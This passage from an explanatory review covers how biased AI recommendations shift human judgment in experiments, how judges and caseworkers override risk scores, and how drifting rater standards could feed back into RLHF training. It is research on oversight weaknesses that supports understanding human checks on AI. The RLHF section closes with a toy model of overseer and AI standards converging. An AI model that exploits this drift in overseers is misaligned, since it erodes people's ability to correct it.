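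### Distrust and a test of unconscious bias

Thinking poorly of the AI did not reliably protect participants from its bias. At the end, they rated the quality and importance of its recommendations. Those who rated the quality as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White ones. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant, severe bias changed decisions by an average of 4 points when it matched the stereotypes and 49 when it went against them.

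Wilson and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory, and people's ratings may partly reflect how they had already decided to use the AI. But people who resist an AI are presumably more likely to call its advice poor or unimportant. Resisters should therefore be overrepresented in these groups, which makes the remaining shifts harder to dismiss.

The researchers also had some participants take an implicit association test before screening CVs and the others take it afterwards. This timed sorting task measures how readily someone links, for example, White people with high status, and some employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking it first raised the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs by about 13 percentage points. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the main change was that the preference for them in low-status jobs fell by a similar amount.

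The evidence for this benefit is weak. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The effect also didn't detectably depend on what the AI had recommended, so a participant who had taken the test would presumably lean towards Black candidates for a management job even if the AI was already recommending only Black candidates. This could offset one particular bias, but it would not help an overseer tell a biased tool from a fair one.

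### When agreeing costs nothing

The experiment needed matched CVs to ensure that any difference between the groups came from race. But matching also made it easy to go along with the AI. When four candidates are equally good, picking the two it recommends saves effort and does the employer no harm. Participants may have used the recommendations to break ties without giving up their own views about race or merit.

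The matching also made the bias hard to notice. A fair tool that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both from the same group one time in three, so a severely biased set of recommendations gave participants little reason to be suspicious. Participants who saw such a set saw only one, though the moderate bias in another round might have given them a second clue. The researchers had also told participants that the study was about whether the AI resembled human judgment and saved time. Participants' failure to notice the bias is therefore weak evidence that people can't detect bias.

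The experiment could not show whether participants would follow a biased recommendation over a plainly better candidate, because the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate. Following the AI in that case would be more worrying. Participants chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of the 2,300 screenings (15%), which the researchers excluded. Some participants were evidently not reading closely, and people who read in a hurry have more reason to rely on a recommendation.

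In the European experiment, by contrast, the applicants differed, the choices affected people's pay, and the researchers had disclosed the bias. Compliance was much lower, but the participants were also professionals and saw the AI's advice as grades, so it is impossible to say which differences mattered. A better experiment would vary how much worse the favoured candidate was, to find the point at which people stop following the tool.

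The bias is still harmful, because real shortlists often contain several people who could do the job, and a tool that breaks every tie in favour of one group will exclude many members of the other. An overseer who reviews these choices one at a time will find each defensible. To see the unfairness, somebody has to count how often the tool chooses each group.

### Hiring decisions after the AI has gone

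Wilson's participants always decided without an AI before deciding with one, so their results cannot show whether the bias lasted. Kuhl and Bush (2025) tested this in *When Bias Backfires*. Participants chose between two job candidates 20 times alone, 20 times with an AI, and then 20 more times alone, in sessions averaging 28 minutes. They saw an AI-generated headshot of each candidate and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills.

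In each phase, 14 of the 20 pairs paired a man with a woman. In these pairs, the AI always recommended the man to half of the participants and always recommended the woman to the other half. Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would supposedly have led to a different result. For example, they might read that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's education score had been higher. These explanations were false because the AI chose by gender, so a higher score would have made no difference.

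When the candidates were similarly qualified, participants agreed with the AI about 70% of the time. Only 8 of the 294 people in the main analysis reported any systematic bias. Participants had much more evidence of bias than Wilson's did, because a tool that ignored gender would favour the same gender in all 14 pairs only about once in 8,000 times. More than 8 people probably noticed the bias, since the count comes from an optional question about whether people had noticed anything about the AI. About a third of participants had nothing to report, and some may have noticed the pattern without writing it down.

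Once the AI was gone, participants who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender the AI had favoured, while those who had seen explanations shifted the other way. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations made people dimly aware of the bias and led them to overcompensate for it.

This finding needs replicating before anyone relies on it. The researchers predicted that people would move towards the AI's bias whether or not they saw explanations, but found no significant movement in that direction across all the groups. The evidence is a statistical interaction, meaning that the AI's bias had different effects with and without explanations. Explanations made no significant difference to how often people agreed with the AI while they were using it, so it is odd that they would matter so much afterwards.

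The study also probably measured each person's change in gender preference from only one or two choices in each phase. To keep qualifications from affecting the result, the researchers considered only pairs in which the man and woman had the same total score, which left 130 people with usable choices both before and after the AI. Given the spread of scores they report, a man and a woman would tie only about 8% of the time, or roughly once in 14 pairs.

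### Errors that continued without the AI

A simpler task provides stronger evidence of persistence. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed participants images of imaginary tissue samples made up of dark and light cells and asked whether each came from a patient with a fictitious disease. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the other half, if most were light. Everyone had to pass a practice round before starting.

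The AI was right about most samples but always wrong about those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. In the first experiment, 169 students classified 60 samples, including ten of this kind. Students with the AI got an average of 2.2 of those ten wrong, compared with 0.7 for students without it.

The other two experiments tested people after the AI was removed. In one, 199 people classified 60 samples, either with or without the AI, and then all of them classified 25 more without it. On the affected samples, people who had the AI made errors 35% of the time, compared with 6% for those who didn't. After the AI was removed, the first group still made errors 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the second. The gap shrank from 29 percentage points to 13, so a little under half of the AI's effect remained.

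In the last experiment, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, some starting with the AI and others without. Those who started with the AI had an error rate of 37% on the affected samples, which fell only to 33% when they continued alone. Those who started alone had an error rate of 7%, which rose to 37% once they had the AI, so practising without it first had not protected them.

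People could not have been ratifying the AI's answers at this point, because it was no longer giving any. But Vicente and Matute point out that they may have been slow to start paying attention again after relying on the AI. To test whether people had learned its bias, the researchers added samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gave no answer. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 58% of these samples in the direction of its errors, compared with 43% for people who hadn't. In the third, the figures were 74% for people who had already used the AI and 53% for those who had yet to use it. Inattention alone should have produced random answers, so the lean towards the AI's errors suggests that people had learned something from it.

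Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to prevent this. In the third experiment, about 81% of participants reported detecting errors in its recommendations. Unlike the many participants in the hiring experiment who apparently saw no pattern, they knew the AI was fallible and had a clear rule to check it against.

### Whether a warning stops the bias from lasting

In a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used the same task in three experiments to test whether warnings would help. In the first, 175 students were told either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. While they used the AI, their error rates on the affected samples were 13%, 20% and 29% respectively. After the AI was removed, the rates fell to 7%, 13% and 19%, and the differences between the groups were no longer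 statistically significant.

The students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22% on average, close to the true 17%, but they still made the most mistakes. Evidently, people can know roughly how often a tool is wrong without knowing which of its answers to reject.

In the second experiment, some of the 198 participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. After the AI was removed, those who had read the warning misclassified about 14% of the affected samples, compared with 28% for those who had not. But the warning made no significant difference to how people classified the ambiguous samples. They followed the direction of the AI's bias 59% of the time with the warning and 66% without it. In the third experiment, with 243 people, those who had used the AI made more errors than those who had never used it, although the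 warning gave some protection.

The general warning took one screen to read and roughly halved the errors that lasted, so it would be worth trying elsewhere. The results for the ambiguous samples are less encouraging for overseers, because many of the decisions that organisations leave to human judgment have no clear answer in the rules.

### Drifting towards the AI before seeing its answer

People's judgments can also change while they are still using the AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In one task, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. An initial group of 50 people called 53% of the sets sad, and an AI trained on their answers exaggerated this small error,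 calling 65% of new sets sad.

Another 50 people then judged 150 sets alone and 300 with this AI. For each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer about a third of the time.

More importantly, the participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's answer for that set, also shifted toward the AI's bias. These participants had called 49.9% of the sets sad when working alone. With the AI, the figure averaged 56.3%, rising from 50.7% in the first block of rounds to 61.4% in the last. By the end, their supposedly independent answers already contained much of the AI's bias, which is the problem described earlier with asking people for a decision before showing them the advice.

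The drift did not occur when people saw other participants' answers instead of the AI's, and it was weaker when the researchers presented the AI as a human or humans as an AI. The effect therefore seems to depend both on the AI's behavior, since its errors are more consistent than a person's, and on what people expect of an AI.

Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from the AI can be rational for someone who believes it is better at the task. The experiment ended while people were still using the AI, so it does not show whether the drift would last.

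### From seeing to valuing

The persistence experiments tested quite different kinds of judgment, and all of them were short.

| Study | Judgment | People | Rounds before, with and after AI | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhl and Bush | Which candidate to hire | 294 (130 for persistence) | 20, 20, 20 | Not when scores tied |
| Vicente and Matute (2023), second experiment | Whether a sample is diseased | 199 | 0, 60, 25 | Yes, except for ambiguous samples |
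| Vicente and Matute (2023), third experiment | Whether a sample is diseased | 197 | 0, 40, 40, or 40, 40, 0 | Yes, except for ambiguous samples |
| Vicente and Matute (2026), second experiment | Whether a sample is diseased | 198 | 0, 60, 25 | Yes, except for ambiguous samples |
| Glickman and Sharot, faces task | Whether faces look sad | 50 | 150, 300, 0 | Yes |

The tissue and face tasks involve perception and classification, which correspond to estimating the risk in the bail example. They show that a tool can leave people with distorted estimates, but not that it can leave them with a new threshold for acceptable risk, because the participants never had to set one.

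The diagnostic story could have engaged participants' values, since missing a disease usually seems worse than a false alarm. In the first warning experiment, people followed the AI more readily when it mistakenly called a healthy sample diseased. But when Vicente and Matute tested this directly in the later experiments, the type of mistake made no significant difference. Participants were probably learning how to label a certain kind of picture, without thinking much about the patients.

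The hiring experiment comes closest to testing whether people absorb an AI's values, because a preference for the man when two candidates have equal scores is not a misreading of the scores. But the preference could still come from a new factual belief. Someone who watches an apparently competent AI recommend men 14 times may conclude that men do the job better, and choose them for that reason while valuing fairness as much as before. Kuhl and Bush did not ask participants how well they expected each candidate to perform, so their results cannot distinguish a change in values from a change in factual beliefs.

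It is hard to know whether values would be more or less durable than perceptions. Participants in the tissue experiments had learned their rule only minutes before they met the AI, while a judge may have spent decades forming a view about when jail is justified, which should make the judge harder to influence. But a judge whose threshold for jail has moved has nothing like the tissue cells to check it against.

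The chatbot conversations described earlier changed moral judgments for two weeks, but those chatbots argued for a position. A tool that only gives scores or recommendations may influence people less in one sitting, but an overseer may use it every working day for years. Testing whether daily use changes overseers' values would mean following them for months.

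## Judges and caseworkers who override the score

Some courts and child-welfare agencies have used risk scores for years, and their records show what overseers did when a score conflicted with their own standards. Virginia's courts adopted scores for felony sentencing in 2001 and 2002. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how sentences changed afterwards.

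### A score that counted youth as a risk

Virginia wanted to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, to free up beds for violent offenders serving longer terms. From July 2002, courts scored people who would normally go to jail or prison for drug, larceny or fraud offences by how likely they were to be convicted of another felony within three years. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, the front page of the judge's worksheet recommended "Alternative Punishment", such as probation. The judge could ignore the recommendation without giving a reason, because the ordinary sentence still complied with the state's guidelines.

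The score weighted age heavily. Being under 30 added 13 points, while having been to jail or prison at least five times as an adult added only nine. Courts have traditionally done the opposite, treating youth as a reason for leniency because young people are more impulsive and so less to blame. A judge who adopted the score's standard would have to give up that tradition.

### Comparing defendants at the cut-off and over time

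To see whether the recommendation made any difference, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut-off with otherwise similar defendants just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So judges did respond to the tool, although they followed only 44% of its recommendations for an alternative punishment. (Most felony convictions come from guilty pleas, so some of these decisions were really the prosecutor's.)

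We can learn little from this comparison about defendants far from the cut-off, or about young people as a group. To study them, the researchers compared sentences in the two years before and after July 2002. They measured how much the incarceration rate changed for defendants under 23 relative to older ones. They then subtracted the same relative change among defendants not eligible for a score, to remove any general shift in how courts treated the young. Young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, and their sentences became about 12% longer.

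The researchers also simulated full compliance with the tool, in which everyone below the cut-off avoided jail and everyone above it got a sentence that depended only on their score and the guidelines. Young defendants' relative chance of incarceration rose by 15 points in the simulation. In practice, judges had therefore moved about a quarter of the way towards the tool's treatment of young people. The result for sentence length is similar, whether the increase under full compliance is 45% or 53%. The working paper gives both figures, in different passages.

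These figures come from the 2019 working paper. In the abstract of the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) give no figures for age but reach the same conclusion. They report that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, "suggestive of alternative objectives", and that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

### Whether the leniency was a value

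Several results suggest that judges were lenient towards young defendants because they cared about something besides risk, rather than because they thought the score overstated the risk. Among defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare those under 23 from jail or prison. This was true even above the cut-off, where only 16% of defendants avoided incarceration and judges had to justify departures from the guidelines in writing. Judges were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people, who might attract sympathy for reasons unrelated to risk.

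Stevenson and Doleac also built their own risk score, using a more flexible statistical method, to see whether judges were spotting dangers that the official score had missed. Their score did not predict when judges would depart from the official one. But it used much the same records, so they could not use it to test whether judges had learned something useful in the courtroom.

The researchers looked separately at the half of judges who relied most on the tool, measured by how much their decisions changed at the cut-off. Among these judges, sentences for young defendants rose about as much as in the state as a whole, and far less than they would have if the judges had fully followed the tool. These judges apparently used the score for many purposes without accepting how it scored young defendants.

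The study did not measure how risky the judges thought each defendant was. A judge might believe that a 20-year-old thief will soon grow out of stealing without contradicting the score, which covered only the next three years. Whether three years is the right period is also partly a question of values. Judges most likely kept an old standard, but some may also have kept an old belief about young offenders.

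### Shorter sentences from a tool meant to lengthen them

Virginia's separate score for sex offenders had the opposite purpose. A high score raised the maximum sentence in the guidelines by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score changed nothing. Defendants just above the first cut-off got sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. Yet after the state introduced the score in July 2001, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24% overall. Judges' greater leniency towards low scorers must have more than offset the longer sentences for high scorers.

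Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the score gave judges political cover. In interviews, many judges mentioned the risk of being blamed for a bad release, and a low score could reduce that risk. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a criminal whose case featured in political attack adverts in the 1980s. Their explanation resembles Albright's for the lenient bail recommendations in Kentucky, except that in Virginia the cover helped judges do something the tool's designers did not want.

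Judges might instead have learned from the score that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had believed. The researchers doubt this, because the score only ranked offenders against one another and gave no probability of reoffending. But a ranking can change a judge's mind about particular people. A judge who already treated every rapist as highly dangerous might become more lenient toward those ranked near the bottom but have no room to be harsher toward those near the top. The political-cover hypothesis is plausible, and judges proposed it, but the sentencing data do not test it directly.

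### Fading use and unequal leniency

Judges came to rely less on the nonviolent score. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and was usually too small to detect after that. The share of low-risk defendants who received an alternative punishment also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. This suggests that judges had not absorbed the tool's standard. If they had, they would no longer have needed a recommendation to apply it, but they should have kept sparing low-risk defendants from jail.

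Some judges had always doubted the score's value. Stevenson and Doleac quote one who said, "I also don't go to psychics", and cite a survey in which 38% of Virginia judges said they relied mainly on judicial experience.

Judges' own standards were not always better than the tool's. Among defendants above the cut-off, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants from incarceration than White defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. There was no significant difference below the cut-off in the full working paper, but according to another 2019 abstract of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, judges followed recommendations for leniency more often for White defendants.

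The researchers found no change in racial disparities across the state, but they could not rule out a moderate increase. Among the judges who relied most on the score, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to White defendants'. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because these judges made more exceptions for White defendants than for Black defendants with the same scores. Judges used the same discretion to protect young people.

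### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

In Virginia, the score worked as designed, and judges disagreed with what it implied. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, a software fault showed some child-welfare workers the wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether workers followed mistaken scores.

Workers on the county's hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have had a score from 1 to 20 that reflects the chance that a child will be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, but workers can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

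The fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool sometimes left out parts of a family's history. Most of the scores it displayed were still correct or nearly correct. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared the corrected ones with those workers had seen.

Workers clearly used the tool. They investigated 71% of the cases it marked as mandatory, up from 58% of the cases it would have marked before it was introduced. But they also spotted some scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

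Workers overrode 34% of all the mandatory labels they saw and 43% of those that appeared by mistake. Because the 34% includes the mistaken labels, the difference between the override rates for mistaken and correct labels was slightly more than 9 points. That difference is modest, but workers needed a supervisor's approval to override any label.

The follow-up investigations suggest that the workers' instincts were good. In the 11-to-15 range, more than half of the families investigated despite a displayed score that was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% in other investigated cases.

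### A second look at the same fault

The fault did not occur at random, so the affected cases may have differed from the others in more than their scores. In a later paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared cases with the same true score, adjusting for the type of allegation, the worker who took the call and the month.

Their regression shows that the wrong labels had some influence on workers' decisions. Other things equal, wrongly leaving out a mandatory label cut the odds of an investigation by about 20%. Wrongly adding one roughly doubled the odds, though that increase could be due to chance. The researchers describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias and conclude that workers still overrode the tool appropriately in most cases.

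Among cases with the same true score, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. Seeing a lower score can hardly have made workers more worried, so the affected cases must have looked more serious in some way that the regression does not capture, perhaps because of what the caller said. Some of the workers' apparent skill at catching errors may therefore reflect which cases the fault happened to affect.

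The later paper also found that racial and socioeconomic disparities in investigations were substantially smaller than they would have been if the tool had decided alone. The researchers attribute this to workers' use of information besides the score. The finding is further evidence that workers kept their own way of judging cases, but it does not show whether they were deliberately correcting for unfairness.

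### A wrong number and a wrong value

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still listen to the caller and look up the correct information in the family's records. The workers had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. The calls and records were something like the accurate gauges in Skitka's flight simulator, and the workers had the experience to interpret them.

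Those resources would have been less useful against a misaligned cut-off. If every score had been correct but the county had put the line for mandatory investigations at 12 instead of 18, workers could not have found the mistake in any family's records. They could only have compared the line with their own thresholds. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool's introduction would catch wrong scores as well as earlier hires did. The same question applies to values, since a new worker may never have set a threshold without the tool.

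Workers could also correct individual scores without discovering that the tool had a fault. This would protect the families in those cases but leave the tool wrong for everyone else. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the information behind each score might have revealed the fault, though they warn that it might instead have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

The county data don't show how many overrides were disagreements about values. Workers rejected about a third of the mandatory labels. Some may have thought the county's threshold was too strict, and others may have heard something reassuring on the phone. The overall investigation rate doesn't settle this either. It stayed at around 45% in the first study, probably because the agency was already investigating as many cases as it could handle.

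An older study from Maryland suggests that values can affect which factual errors people catch. As De-Arteaga and colleagues describe it, clerical mistakes sometimes led to the wrong sentencing recommendation. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences but discounted those that were mistakenly high. A judge who already favours lighter sentences has less reason to question an error that makes the recommendation too low.

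### A judge in Wisconsin

The randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment mentioned earlier, in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows more directly how a recommendation affects a judge's decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed these decisions in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the tool's scores and its recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant without payment. In the other half, only the researchers knew the recommendation.

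The researchers write that the judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, but that figure is for cases in which the judge had not seen it. It therefore measures how often the judge's own decisions differed from the tool's. When the judge saw the recommendation, disagreement fell to 24.5%. The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published.

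| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge disagreed with the tool | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge required cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge required cash bail when the tool recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The recommendation changed whom the judge released, but hardly changed how many people had to post cash bail. If the judge had adopted the tool's cut-off, that share would have risen from 25% towards 36%. Virginia's nonviolent score similarly moved jail and prison time from low scorers to high scorers without changing the total.

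The trial is also a limited test of absorption. The same judge decided both halves of the cases, so a standard picked up from the tool should have affected decisions even when the recommendation was hidden. But in those cases the judge required cash bail much less often than the tool recommended. The judge may have drifted slightly toward the tool's standard before or during the trial, but clearly had not fully adopted it.

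A judge can keep a standard and still apply it badly, so the researchers also asked whether the recommendations helped the judge make fewer mistakes. They looked at two kinds: releasing someone without payment who then got into trouble, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But because of random assignment, both halves should contain about the same share of people who would behave if released without payment. If the judge released more of these people that way in one half, the judge must have required cash bail from fewer of them there.

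This is how the researchers found that seeing the recommendation did not make the judge more accurate. The judge's overrides were not necessarily correct either. But always following the tool would have been worse in one respect, because it would have required cash bail from more people who did not need it. Recommendations that the researchers obtained from Llama 3, an open-source language model, had the same problem.

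Whether the judge or the tool did better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. The judge was clearly preferable for anyone who thinks needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime by someone released. By the threshold formula, that is anyone who would require bail only when the risk is above about 64%. For lower thresholds, including the 60% used by the judge in the running example, the results were inconclusive. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tested. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases.

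### When judges did worse than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a larger study of bail judges, found much worse results from overrides. It covered a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain. Release rates fell sharply where the recommendation switched to detention, so the judges were paying attention to it. They also overrode it often, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants. For 90% of the judges, these overrides led to more misconduct than following the algorithm would have. The average increase was 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

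Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that judges would not look worse just for having a different threshold. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A strict judge who agreed with the algorithm about who was riskier would detain more people but would do exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

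Some of the people whom the algorithm would have released were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and different judges released different shares of similar defendants. The researchers used the pattern of misconduct across judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone in a given range of scores had gone free. The findings held up under several estimation methods.

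This method also helps explain why the Wisconsin judge looked better. In Wisconsin, the tool's errors included cases where it would have imposed cash bail only because its cut-off was harsh. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness and tested only how well judges and the algorithm chose among defendants. A tool that ranks people accurately but has a bad cut-off could easily do worse than a judge on the Wisconsin measure and better on theirs. The studies also covered different courts, and the Wisconsin judge may have been better than most.

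### What counts as a worse decision

Equalising the release rate does not remove every difference in values. A judge might release 80 of 100 defendants, as the algorithm would, but choose ten 19-year-olds with a 30% risk of misconduct over ten 45-year-olds with a 10% risk. This should produce two extra cases of misconduct among the 80 people released, an increase of 2.5 percentage points, which is about the average gap in the study. Yet the judge could have known every defendant's risk perfectly and chosen to protect the younger ones.

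Angelova and colleagues reply that bail judges are not allowed to choose in this way. In the setting they study, the law lets judges consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, and judges are explicitly told not to pursue other objectives. If judges' only legitimate goal is to prevent misconduct while releasing most defendants, those who fail at it are doing their job badly.

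This is a good answer for a court deciding whether to allow overrides, but it does not establish what the judges were trying to do. Stevenson and Doleac expect reluctance to jail teenagers and young adults to affect bail decisions too, even though bail's only official purpose is prevention. A judge who pursues a forbidden aim may be breaking the rules but has still kept their own standard.

The researchers therefore also looked for signs that the judges had other aims. They found similar results within groups of defendants defined by age, race, education and the seriousness of the charge. If leniency towards young people explained the gap, the gap should have shrunk when they compared defendants of similar ages. The results were also similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, so the judges were not just worrying about a different kind of misconduct.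 These checks would still miss a judge who favoured parents or people with jobs.

The weaker judges' decisions look more like errors than acts of principle. They gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They were also more prone to the reaction described earlier, becoming harsher after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the judges who beat the algorithm said they cared more about mental health, drug use and money. Poor prediction therefore probably explains most of the gap, though some of the weaker judges' errors may reflect prejudice.

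The 10% of judges who did better than the algorithm show that overrides can improve decisions. These judges had similar politics and experience to their colleagues, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, so a court could not have identified them by counting overrides.

Scoring overrides by the outcome the algorithm predicts is still a problem for anyone who wants overseers to catch misaligned values, because it counts any concern for another outcome as a mistake. In bail, misconduct is at least the right outcome to consider under the law. If a tool's target were wrong, the overseers who noticed would be among those who appeared to perform worst.

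### Judges who ignored the tool

A judge can also avoid a tool's influence by never looking at it. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, where courts were supposed to consult a new tool at sentencing. The judges mostly ignored it, calling it "useless" and "a waste of time". Some did not know they were meant to use it. One did not know where its recommendations would appear, asking, "Was it going to come in an email? A news blog?"

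The judges' reasons for not using the tool were largely practical. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had stopped the tool from showing judges a risk score. The tool only encouraged them to order a report on defendants at low or high risk. In many counties, these reports contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant, and in others they already included a different risk assessment. The pandemic had also disrupted the commission's efforts to explain the tool. Even judges who liked risk assessment in general dismissed this tool. Most of the judges worried about racial bias or dehumanisation, but Pruss found that these were secondary reasons for not using it.

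*Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) similarly traces pretrial officers' overrides to personal, professional and organisational pressures, which is another reason not to treat overrides as evidence of checking.

Judges who never read the tool's recommendations cannot have their standards changed by them, but they are not checking the tool either. When their decisions differ from its recommendations, good or bad, it is only by coincidence. If the commission replaced the tool with one designed for much worse aims, these judges would decide cases as before and have nothing to report.

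One of the judges Pruss interviewed came closer to checking the tool. Ordering a report can take 60 days, and a low-risk defendant might have to spend that time in jail waiting for a sentence that would be short. The judge refused to make anyone "sit eight more weeks in jail" because a computer program had recommended a report. The judge had considered the tool's recommendation and decided that the additional information did not justify the extra time in jail.

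## When overseers' judgments train the AI

A Virginia judge could ignore the risk score for years without changing how it was calculated. But developers train language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. If using a model has shifted those people's standards, the next version will learn the new standards.

### Why the method needs a fixed target

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes its three stages. The developer first trains a language model to imitate good answers. Human raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from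 the version from the first stage.

If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, its predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. The formula has no term for the rater or for what the rater has seen before. The method assumes that raters share one stable preference and that their disagreements are random error, which the developer can average out by collecting more ratings.

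Averaging ratings cancels out errors only if the errors point in different directions. Suppose raters prefer a blunt answer to a flattering one 60% of the time, but after months of using chatbots they prefer it only 45% of the time. A reward model trained on a million new ratings would learn the 45% very precisely. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this argument, as a hypothesis to test, about raters who work under stress. The statistics are the same for raters who have all used the same AI.

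Raters may not have a firm standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up their answers on the spot, especially on questions of value. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Developers can also shift ratings on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short clips of a vehicle collecting points in a simple game. The clips could be compared by the points scored or by how good the driving decisions were. People trained to use one of these rules followed it closely, and in some cases rewording the question alone had an effect. The researchers wanted to change how people expressed their preferences without changing what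 they valued. In a follow-up with a new task, people trained on one of the rules did not apply it. This suggests that they had not absorbed the rule, although the researchers think the participants may have been tired.

### Two standards that move

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what could happen when the AI and the overseer influence each other. The overseer's standard starts at 0 and the AI's at 1. In each round, using the AI moves the overseer's standard 20% of the way towards the AI's. The developer then retrains the AI on the overseer's ratings, which moves the AI's standard halfway towards the overseer's.

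| Round | Overseer | AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.312 | 0.376 | 0.064 |
| Eventually | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |

Each round leaves 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the previous gap, so the overseer moves a total of 0.2 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …) = 0.2/0.6, or one third of the original gap.

The AI was supposed to learn a standard of 0, but after this training neither the AI nor the overseer holds that standard. A developer who tracked only agreement would still consider the training a complete success, because the overseer no longer finds anything to correct. In the bail example, if 0 stands for a detention threshold of 60% and 1 for a threshold of 40%, the judge and the AI both end up at about 53%. Both would detain a defendant with a 55% risk, whom the judge would originally have released. If the overseer's standard stays at 0, the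 AI's standard goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and eventually reaches 0.

More generally, if the overseer moves a share *h* of the way in each round and the AI a share *m*, they meet at

*h*/(*h* + *m* − *hm*).

An overseer who moves only 2% toward the AI in each round changes very little overall, because the two meet at about 0.04. If the overseer moves 20% but the AI moves only 10%, they meet at about 0.71. An AI that learns slowly does more damage because it has longer to influence the overseer before they meet.

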